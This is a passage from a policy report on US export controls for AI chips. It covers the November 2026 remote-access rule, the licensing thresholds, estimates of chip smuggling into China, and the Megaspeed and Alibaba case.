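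The unrecorded stock is the outside makers' share of that sum. In millions of H100-equivalents, ignoring chips that wear out:

| Share made outside the scheme | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 12 | 33 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 23 | 65 |

If a tenth of production stayed outside the scheme, the unrecorded stock after three years would be less than a tenth of all chips, but more than one and a half times the whole world's stock at the end of 2025. Whether that is tolerable depends on the purpose of the count. If the authority wants to know who could train a model ahead of everyone else's, the share matters most, and missing 10% may be acceptable. But many weapons-relevant jobs need a fixed amount of computing, and for those the absolute quantity matters.

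The result also depends on how fast the outside makers grow. If Chinese companies made 250,000 H100-equivalents every year, they would add 750,000 in three years. If outside makers started with 1% of production and doubled their share each year, they would add about 10 million.

### Lasting bottlenecks or a second supply chain

The case for relying on chip factories is that they are extremely hard to copy. In late 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity, even though buyers had strong reasons to look for other suppliers. IFP does not expect the new HBM plants of SK Hynix and Micron to reach mass production before 2027. Those plants may then ease the shortage without making chips harder to count, because they will belong to companies that already dominate the market. Huawei's progress also looks modest beside that of these companies. Epoch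 AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

But controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy better foreign products. The November amendment probably adds to this effect. A Chinese company that could previously have a modest chip made at TSMC on an attestation now needs a licence, which gives it a reason to use a Chinese foundry instead. If it does, the United States also loses sight of the order.

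It is harder to show that the controls are the main cause. In early 2026, after Washington had agreed to allow H200 sales, Nvidia paused production for China because Beijing had not yet approved the imports. China's government was therefore choosing to limit foreign chips, and might have built up a domestic industry under any American policy. The memory shortage also helps Chinese suppliers. IFP reports that American computer makers, unable to get enough ordinary memory, were looking to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. Their orders would bring money and experience to CXMT, which makes the type of memory used to build HBM.

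The production figures support the first view for the next few years. Chinese factories are too far behind for their output to rival TSMC's soon, so a count at TSMC and the HBM makers would capture most new AI computing power. The count would be much less useful for finding a weapons programme supplied by Chinese plants, because even 250,000 H100-equivalents a year would fill 250 clusters of 1,000 chips, each large enough to train another AlphaFold 2.

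## Licensing data centres and remote access

The export licence is the main legal tool for controlling where a chip goes after it leaves the factory. The United States has required licences for the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them. Renting out a chip in Poland can now require a licence, depending on who the customer is, even if the chip stays in Poland.

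### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. US law covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. It also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These chips remain under US law after a foreign company builds them into servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

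Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to sell 32 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, to a cloud company in Poland. Whether it needs a licence depends on five things:

- The item. BIS gives each kind of controlled product a number. AI chips for data centres are under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, so US law controls these servers.
- The destination. Some countries require a licence for these products whoever the buyer is. Poland is not one of them.
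- The end user. The seller needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. It also needs one if the buyer is a Chinese company, even if the servers are going to Warsaw.
- The end use. Some uses require a licence whoever the buyer is. Work on weapons of mass destruction is the classic case.
- The seller's knowledge. The end-use rules apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes awareness that it is highly probable. Ignoring obvious signs is no defence.

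When a seller applies for a licence, BIS may start from a presumption of approval or denial, or weigh the case without a presumption.

Sellers can answer the first three questions from an invoice and a company register. The other two are much harder to answer when the buyer is a cloud company, because the use depends on the buyer's customers, whom the seller has never met.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

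BIS first restricted advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Its aim was military, and when it tightened the controls a year later, it cited concerns about China's next generation of advanced weapon systems and military applications of AI, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023).

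The October 2023 revision changed the technical test for a controlled chip. The original test included the speed of the links between chips, which a designer could lower without slowing the chip itself. BIS replaced that measure with performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries. Another new provision covered exports to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and the phrase "for an entity" later led to a dispute about cloud rental.

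The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for these chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for eighteen allies, caps for many other countries, and an allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, that any one recipient could receive without a licence. BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, just as companies were due to comply, the agency said it would drop the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

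In May 2025, BIS advised chip sellers to treat a cloud company's training of AI models for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The advice did not prohibit cloud companies from renting computing power to those customers.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026) loosened the controls on direct sales to China by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers, and the sales may not take factory capacity away from American orders. The Chinese buyer must also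 screen its remote users, so BIS relies on the buyer to stop other Chinese organisations from using the chips.

How much a licensing system keeps out depends heavily on which applications the government approves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, from licensing records released by a congressional committee, that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 sales to China. If all 880,000 had been as fast as an H200, their combined computing power would have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

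BIS issued a further rule, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025, but it is not in force. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), it would extend the restrictions on blacklisted organisations to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. If one blacklisted firm owned 30% of a cloud company and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the cloud company.

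BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension is part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

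The suspension makes little difference to AI chip sales when a blacklisted Chinese company controls the subsidiary, because the chip rules already depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. It matters more when the blacklisted owner is from another country. For example, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian firms on 23 November 2026, but companies that they half-own do not automatically come under the same restrictions.

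### The remote-access rule step by step

After 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, 2026). BIS (2026) says its new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The agency also says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

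The rule's main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Taiwanese company selling servers to Poland now has to do the following:

1. Add up the remote access. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The size of the sale is irrelevant. If the Polish company already rents 800 H100s to Chinese customers, the seller needs a licence for a single additional server.
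2. Include linked data centres. Sites count together if they share work and resources as one system, even if the connection is only digital. If the Polish company had linked sites in Warsaw and Kraków and rented 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each, the total would be about 12.7 million TPP.
3. Trace each customer to its ultimate parent. The Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. BIS also counts a customer with no Chinese owner if it uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or to supply one with models, Holland & Knight explain.
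4. Obtain the data centre's customer checks. The seller must be able to give BIS information about how the Polish company screens its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country indirectly owns or controls them. BIS added this to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.
5. Treat silence as a warning. If the Polish company cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships.
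6. Warn the buyer about later changes. If the sale needs no licence, the seller must still tell the Polish company that it will need BIS's permission before it goes over the limit. This duty falls on whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

BIS will review applications case by case. Most of the usual ways to avoid needing a licence are unavailable. For example, a foreign product with only a small proportion of American parts normally needs no US licence, but that allowance does not apply here.

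The rule has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts on shopping sites and social media. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exception makes commercial sense, since recommendation is a major use of AI chips and has no obvious military value. But the same chips can train a model, so this part of the rule depends more than any other on knowing what the chips are doing.

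Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale finds this provision unclear. The rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift or define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP trigger. The threat will also deter operators that want to buy more chips more than those that already have all they need.

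### Five countries with a stricter rule

A seller now needs a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. It can add other countries to the list, and it has said that it may respond with import restrictions if a government tolerates evasion. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in dealings among companies that the US government has approved in advance.

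Sales in the five countries to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports them every month. The reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, and give the final destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will give BIS a fairly good record of the chips that American companies install in Malaysia, for example.

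The exemption gives American operators an advantage over local ones, such as Malaysian cloud companies, which have to wait for a licence for each purchase. If this shifts ownership towards the American companies, BIS will deal with fewer companies. It will not necessarily know more about their customers, because the monthly reports concern shipments of hardware, although the American operators remain subject to the remote-access limit.

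### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips exceed it, as do five 72-chip racks of its GB200 system.

Dividing 15,832 by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second for each chip, so 758 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of peak speed the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or 2.6 × 10²² a day.

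| Size of training run (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.9 days |
| 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

The table also applies to other mixes of chips with the same aggregate TPP. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would roughly halve the times.

The limit is therefore low enough to make training a leading AI model impractical. A company renting just under 12,000,000 TPP would need over a year to train a model of roughly the scale of GPT-4 (2023), and a decade to train one ten times larger. But it could repeat the training of the protein model AlphaFold 2 in under four days. Many biological models and much military image analysis would also be possible within the limit, so it does little to hinder weapons-relevant work of that size.

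BIS could lower the limit, but it is already small by the industry's standards. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a company receive each year without a licence, although that rule's figure measured chip shipments and the new limit measures access. In May 2025 BIS suggested that exporters look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A cluster of 758 H100s draws only about 1 megawatt before cooling, so it could fit in a small part of such a building.

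Dispersed ownership also weakens the limit, because the rule adds up capacity within one data centre or a group of linked ones but not across unrelated operators. Several cloud companies could each stay below the limit while serving the same Chinese customer, without necessarily knowing about one another. Dividing work among providers in this way is called compute structuring. It is less of a problem for the largest training runs, which need fast connections between chips, than for work that a customer can split into many independent jobs.

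### Whether BIS can license a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. A cloud company that rents out a chip does not send the user an item. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise, for this reason, that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would allow the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new power over remote access if it already had one.

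BIS says it is still regulating the chip. If an operator starts using a chip for a restricted purpose, BIS considers this a transfer within the country, even though the chip stays in its rack. On that view, the licence is for the hardware, and the customer's identity is just a fact about how the operator uses it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) instead describes the change as extending export controls to services that companies provide using controlled items.

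BIS has a stronger case when a seller ships new chips, because that is an ordinary export and the 2018 act lets BIS restrict exports for particular end uses. Its case is weaker when an operator signs a contract with a new customer for chips it already owns, because only the customer sending the jobs has changed. A court could uphold the duty on sellers and reject the duty on operators. BIS would then keep some influence over data centres that need new hardware but could do little about chips already installed.

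### Rentals before November 2026

BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were illegal. The 2023 rule required a licence for exports "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

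The 50% test and the new 12,000,000 TPP limit can give different results. In these examples, a single Chinese company rents H100s from a data centre outside China:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Share of the data centre's compute | Aggregate TPP rented | Test exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | Neither |
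| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 19.0 million | Both |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | 12,000,000 TPP |

A small data centre with one large Chinese customer is therefore at risk under the older provision, even if it is far below the new limit. A hyperscaler could rent more chips to the same customer without coming near 50%.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and BIS's own record supports the firm's view. When BIS introduced the "for an entity" wording in October 2023, it asked the public how it should deal with cloud services that train AI. In May 2025, it described training for Chinese customers as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, which would have been odd if such training was often already illegal. National Law Review also notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services.

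BIS's reading is still plausible for some deals. If a Chinese company arranges for a Malaysian firm to buy chips and then uses nearly all of them, the Malaysian firm looks much like a purchasing agent. The reading is harder to defend for a data centre that bought chips for general use and later found that one Chinese customer accounted for 51% of its business.

### Data centres inside the United States

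The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States. A chip in Virginia has not left the country, so there is no export to license. Nor is there an in-country transfer, which by definition takes place in a foreign country. According to National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company renting chips from an American site.

This is a large omission, since most of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia may be able to rent them in Texas. The omission also fits poorly with the rule's purpose, since any danger from access to the chips does not depend on where the data centre is.

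One reason to treat American sites differently is that American courts can order an operator in Texas to hand over records or cut off a customer, which they cannot easily do in Malaysia. Another is that the chips are less likely to end up in China. But these advantages help only if someone notices the customer. The main reason for omitting American sites is probably that BIS's legal powers concern exports. A law that covered remote access directly, as the Remote Access Security Act would, could apply even to chips that had never left the United States.

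### The burden on small operators

The rule creates the most work for companies with many customers and small legal teams. A small cloud company must find out who ultimately owns or controls each business customer, whether any customer is training models for someone else, and whether its own sites count as linked. It must then satisfy its chip supplier, which also has reason to be cautious. Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden throughout the supply chain. WilmerHale expects the low limit to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's allowance would have.

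Small operators cannot avoid this work by staying below the limit. A Polish company with 2,000 H100s and no Chinese customers does not need a licence, but its supplier must still be able to show that it had no reason to suspect otherwise. If the company keeps poor records, it may lose the sale because of the presumption about silence. A supplier with more orders than it can fill may prefer large customers whose paperwork is easier to check.

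BIS's approach makes practical sense because the agency cannot inspect thousands of foreign data centres, but a few companies supply most of the chips and can withhold them. Making the supplier responsible gives every operator that wants more chips a reason to investigate its customers. Computer exporters in the 1990s had little incentive to investigate buyers, but the new rule makes it risky not to.

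The checks still depend on information that the supplier cannot verify, and each reseller between the data centre and the final user adds another company that BIS has to trust. The checks also focus more on a customer's nationality than on its work, so they may identify a Chinese hospital as readily as a Chinese missile designer but would not flag a weapons programme in a country outside D:5.

### Changes now before Congress

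Congress may soon replace part of this system. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, as the leaders of both houses already had. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. The defence bill has not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

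Reports differ on how strict the AI Overwatch Act would be. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland, writing a few days later, reports that the act would block sales for at least 18 months of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200. Either version would reduce BIS's freedom to approve large sales like those it approved in early 2026.

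A statute on remote access would also largely settle whether the government has power over cloud services in future, but it might not settle whether rentals before November 2026 were illegal. Companies have to decide whether to report those rentals before a court has ruled on BIS's reading.

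## Chips that pass through intermediaries

Whether a chip sale needs an export licence depends on what the seller knows at the time, but the chip may change hands several times afterwards. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg tried in November 2026 to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre, where it could not lawfully be without a US licence. A Chinese company had pledged the rack as security for a loan, and the bank's filings included its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it or when, and Bloomberg could not trace it further.

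### What each seller knows

As a chip moves from Nvidia through server makers, distributors and resellers to a cloud company, each seller usually knows only its own buyer. A distributor may promise to check its buyers, but the server maker can rarely see whether it does.

A single careless or dishonest seller is enough for a chip to be diverted. If nine out of ten sellers check their buyers properly, the chance that all five sellers of a chip sold five times do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The real chance is probably lower, because smugglers look for sellers who don't check.

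Manufacturers are also harder to hold legally responsible when their chips reach the final buyer through intermediaries. Daniel Gerkin, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters in 2024 that chips could reach China without the manufacturer's knowledge, and that the government would find it hard to act against a manufacturer that had done enough due diligence. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*, which reports his comments, also says that buying and selling these chips is legal in China. Chinese dealers therefore advertise them and public institutions publish their purchases, so researchers can count the advertisements and purchase records.

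### Estimates of diversion

*Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch combined two separate estimates, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one of chips on sale in China, to reach a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first estimate starts from twelve alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up nine-tenths of the total: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000) and chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000). Epoch then adjusts the total for doubtful and undetected cases. A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows:

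1. Allow for chips that may not have reached China. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of the Megaspeed chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,000. With 30,000 from the other cases, that makes 191,000.
2. Allow for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch's middle assumption is that 80% of what is alleged is accurate, which leaves 153,000.
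3. Divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's middle assumption is 25%, which gives about 610,000.

Epoch's own median estimate for this half of the work is 530,000, based on a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input.

The third step, estimating the share of smuggling that comes to light, matters most. The simplified calculation gives 190,000 if that share is 80% and 1.5 million if it is 10%. Epoch's range for this estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this assumption could account for nearly all of its width. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch based its figure partly on tax evasion, where about 25% of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where 33% do.

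The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors that year, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch then raises the result to account for the smuggled chips that never pass through a dealer, which it assumes are about 18% of the total. This method gives a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

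The two results are close, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch combined them by averaging the random draws, which also narrows the final range. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS modelled smuggling through shell companies that re-export small lots and through real cloud companies that buy large lots and send on a portion. As a check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers reported implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

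Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. This only weakly confirms the CNAS figure, since Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also starts from the CNAS figure.

In mid-2025, American officials gave a much lower estimate of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips having reached China, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). That now looks too low. The later Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million went to China in April and May 2025 alone, which would be about 16,000 chips at the ratio of chips to dollars that Epoch uses for the case.

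### The gap in the customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that does not require guessing a detection rate. A lawful shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and as an import in China's. Epoch AI compared these records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

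Smuggling would produce this pattern, because a smuggler has a reason to hide the servers from Malaysian customs, while the Chinese importer has much less reason to hide a purchase that is legal in China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling by all routes.

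Epoch says only that the data are consistent with smuggling, and the gap could have other causes. Two customs services can classify the same machine differently. They can also record different trading partners when goods pass through a third country, because one may list where the goods were made and the other where they went next. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips.

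Seizures are tiny compared with the gap in the customs records. In June 2026, Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers were declared as computer components and bound for another Asian country. Their value was 0.4% of the gap.

### Universities and military buyers

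Chinese procurement records identify some of the buyers. A September 2026 study of these records and of trade data by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a larger contract, and the sellers were often regional companies that Nvidia had not authorised. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

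These numbers cannot indicate how much smuggling there is, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. The documents are more useful for showing how little a buyer's stated purpose reveals. In one of several examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800 data-centre chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university has also been a supplier to a ship-design institute that belongs to China's state-owned naval shipbuilder. The chips may well be for the terminal, but nothing in the tender confirms this or rules it out.

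The evidence is stronger for Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States blacklisted it in 2001 over alleged involvement in missile proliferation. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200 chips for about $123,000 from a little-known Chinese supplier, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The university also signed five contracts that year to rent Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. In April one of its institutes rented at least 24 A100 chips for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

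The records do not show whether the simulations were for weapons or for civilian engineering. By Epoch's conversion, 24 A100s equal about eight H100s, or 1% of the capacity that triggers the November 2026 remote-access rule.

Some institutions may also have bought old stock. The A100 could legally be exported to China until October 2022 and the A800 until a year later, so a university that bought either chip in 2026 may have received one that entered the country legally. When Reuters found similar purchases in 2024, Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions. That explanation does not apply to the H200, which came out after the controls began.

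Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a business-intelligence company. He traced a network of 374 companies that included military units, defence universities, shell companies and commercial middlemen, and found that military buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries and rented computing. Chinese military units sought advanced Nvidia chips in about 500 of the records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, though some of these requests may not have led to purchases.

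### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, which rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, is the best-documented example of a buyer whose chips investigators have struggled to track. By Bloomberg's count, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 chips.

There are suspicions that some of Megaspeed's chips physically went to China, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used others that stayed in Malaysia. Moving the chips to China without a licence would clearly have broken US law. Remote use was apparently lawful before November 2026, though BIS now disputes this where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre.

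#### The companies and the money

Megaspeed's owner is another Singaporean company, Swiftdata. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. In Malaysia, Megaspeed operated through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to a New York Times review of trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*.

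The New York Times later reported, on the word of unnamed people, how Alibaba came to use the chips. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, a summary on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, describes the arrangement:

1. Alibaba committed itself to renting computing power from Megaspeed.
2. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money from investors, and bought Nvidia chips.
3. Speedmatrix ran the machines in a data centre in Johor that belongs to the Malaysian company YTL.
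4. Alibaba and its own customers used the chips over cables that ran through Singapore to China.

Company records show that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex also paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity, and that such prepayments are common in the industry, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

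Other documents list a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. Each system cost about $3.45 million, which suggests that they were whole racks. These documents make it plausible that Alibaba was a very large customer, but they do not identify who used the capacity or show that any hardware went to China.

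#### The missing chips

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because Nvidia staff who visited its sites catalogued equipment with about 86,000 chips, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Machines in storage, in transit or at sites the staff had not visited could explain part of the difference. US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to press allegations that Senator Cotton's office repeated in an October 2025 letter. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products, according to CryptoNewsNavigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

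The national estimate depends on how many of the 50,000 went to China. If none did, the result of the simplified calculation above falls from about 610,000 H100-equivalents to 435,000.

The Shanghai rack has not settled whether Megaspeed diverted hardware. Shanghai Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack, says it is a service provider to Megaspeed and that the relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the hardware, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

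All the companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had inspected its sites and found no illegal transfers. The ministry replied in November 2026 that its visits were routine and that it had not cleared anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. YTL calls the reports about its data centre "completely untrue" and says it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*.

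#### What each party could see

| Party | What it could see | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its sales, what Megaspeed told it about customers, and the machines present during visits | Movements between visits, and the jobs on the chips |
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Deliveries, locations and direct customers | The identity and purpose of a customer's own clients |
| YTL, as landlord | Its tenant, the power draw and the equipment in the building | Who used the machines over the network |
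| Alibaba and Apex | Their payments, the assets pledged to Apex and any capacity they rented | Megaspeed's dealings with other customers |
| Malaysian customs | Declared imports and exports | Undeclared exports and all remote use |
| BIS | Licence applications, tips and the results of its own visits | Most sales that needed no licence |

Malaysia did not require a licence to import AI chips or a list of a data centre's end users, though it is now drafting a disclosure law. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for US chips leaving the country, after most of the known shipments to Speedmatrix had arrived.

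Outsiders sometimes found clues that the formal checks did not cover. The intelligence firm Infrawatch found computer systems bearing Alibaba's name, including software for monitoring equipment remotely, on YTL's network at the site. This supports the account of Alibaba's involvement but does not show how much computing power the company used or for what.

Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, which might have limited the arrangement. But a partner could stay under 49% overall and still have one data centre that worked almost entirely for Alibaba, and BIS's test for the older rentals applies to each data centre separately.

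#### The blacklisting

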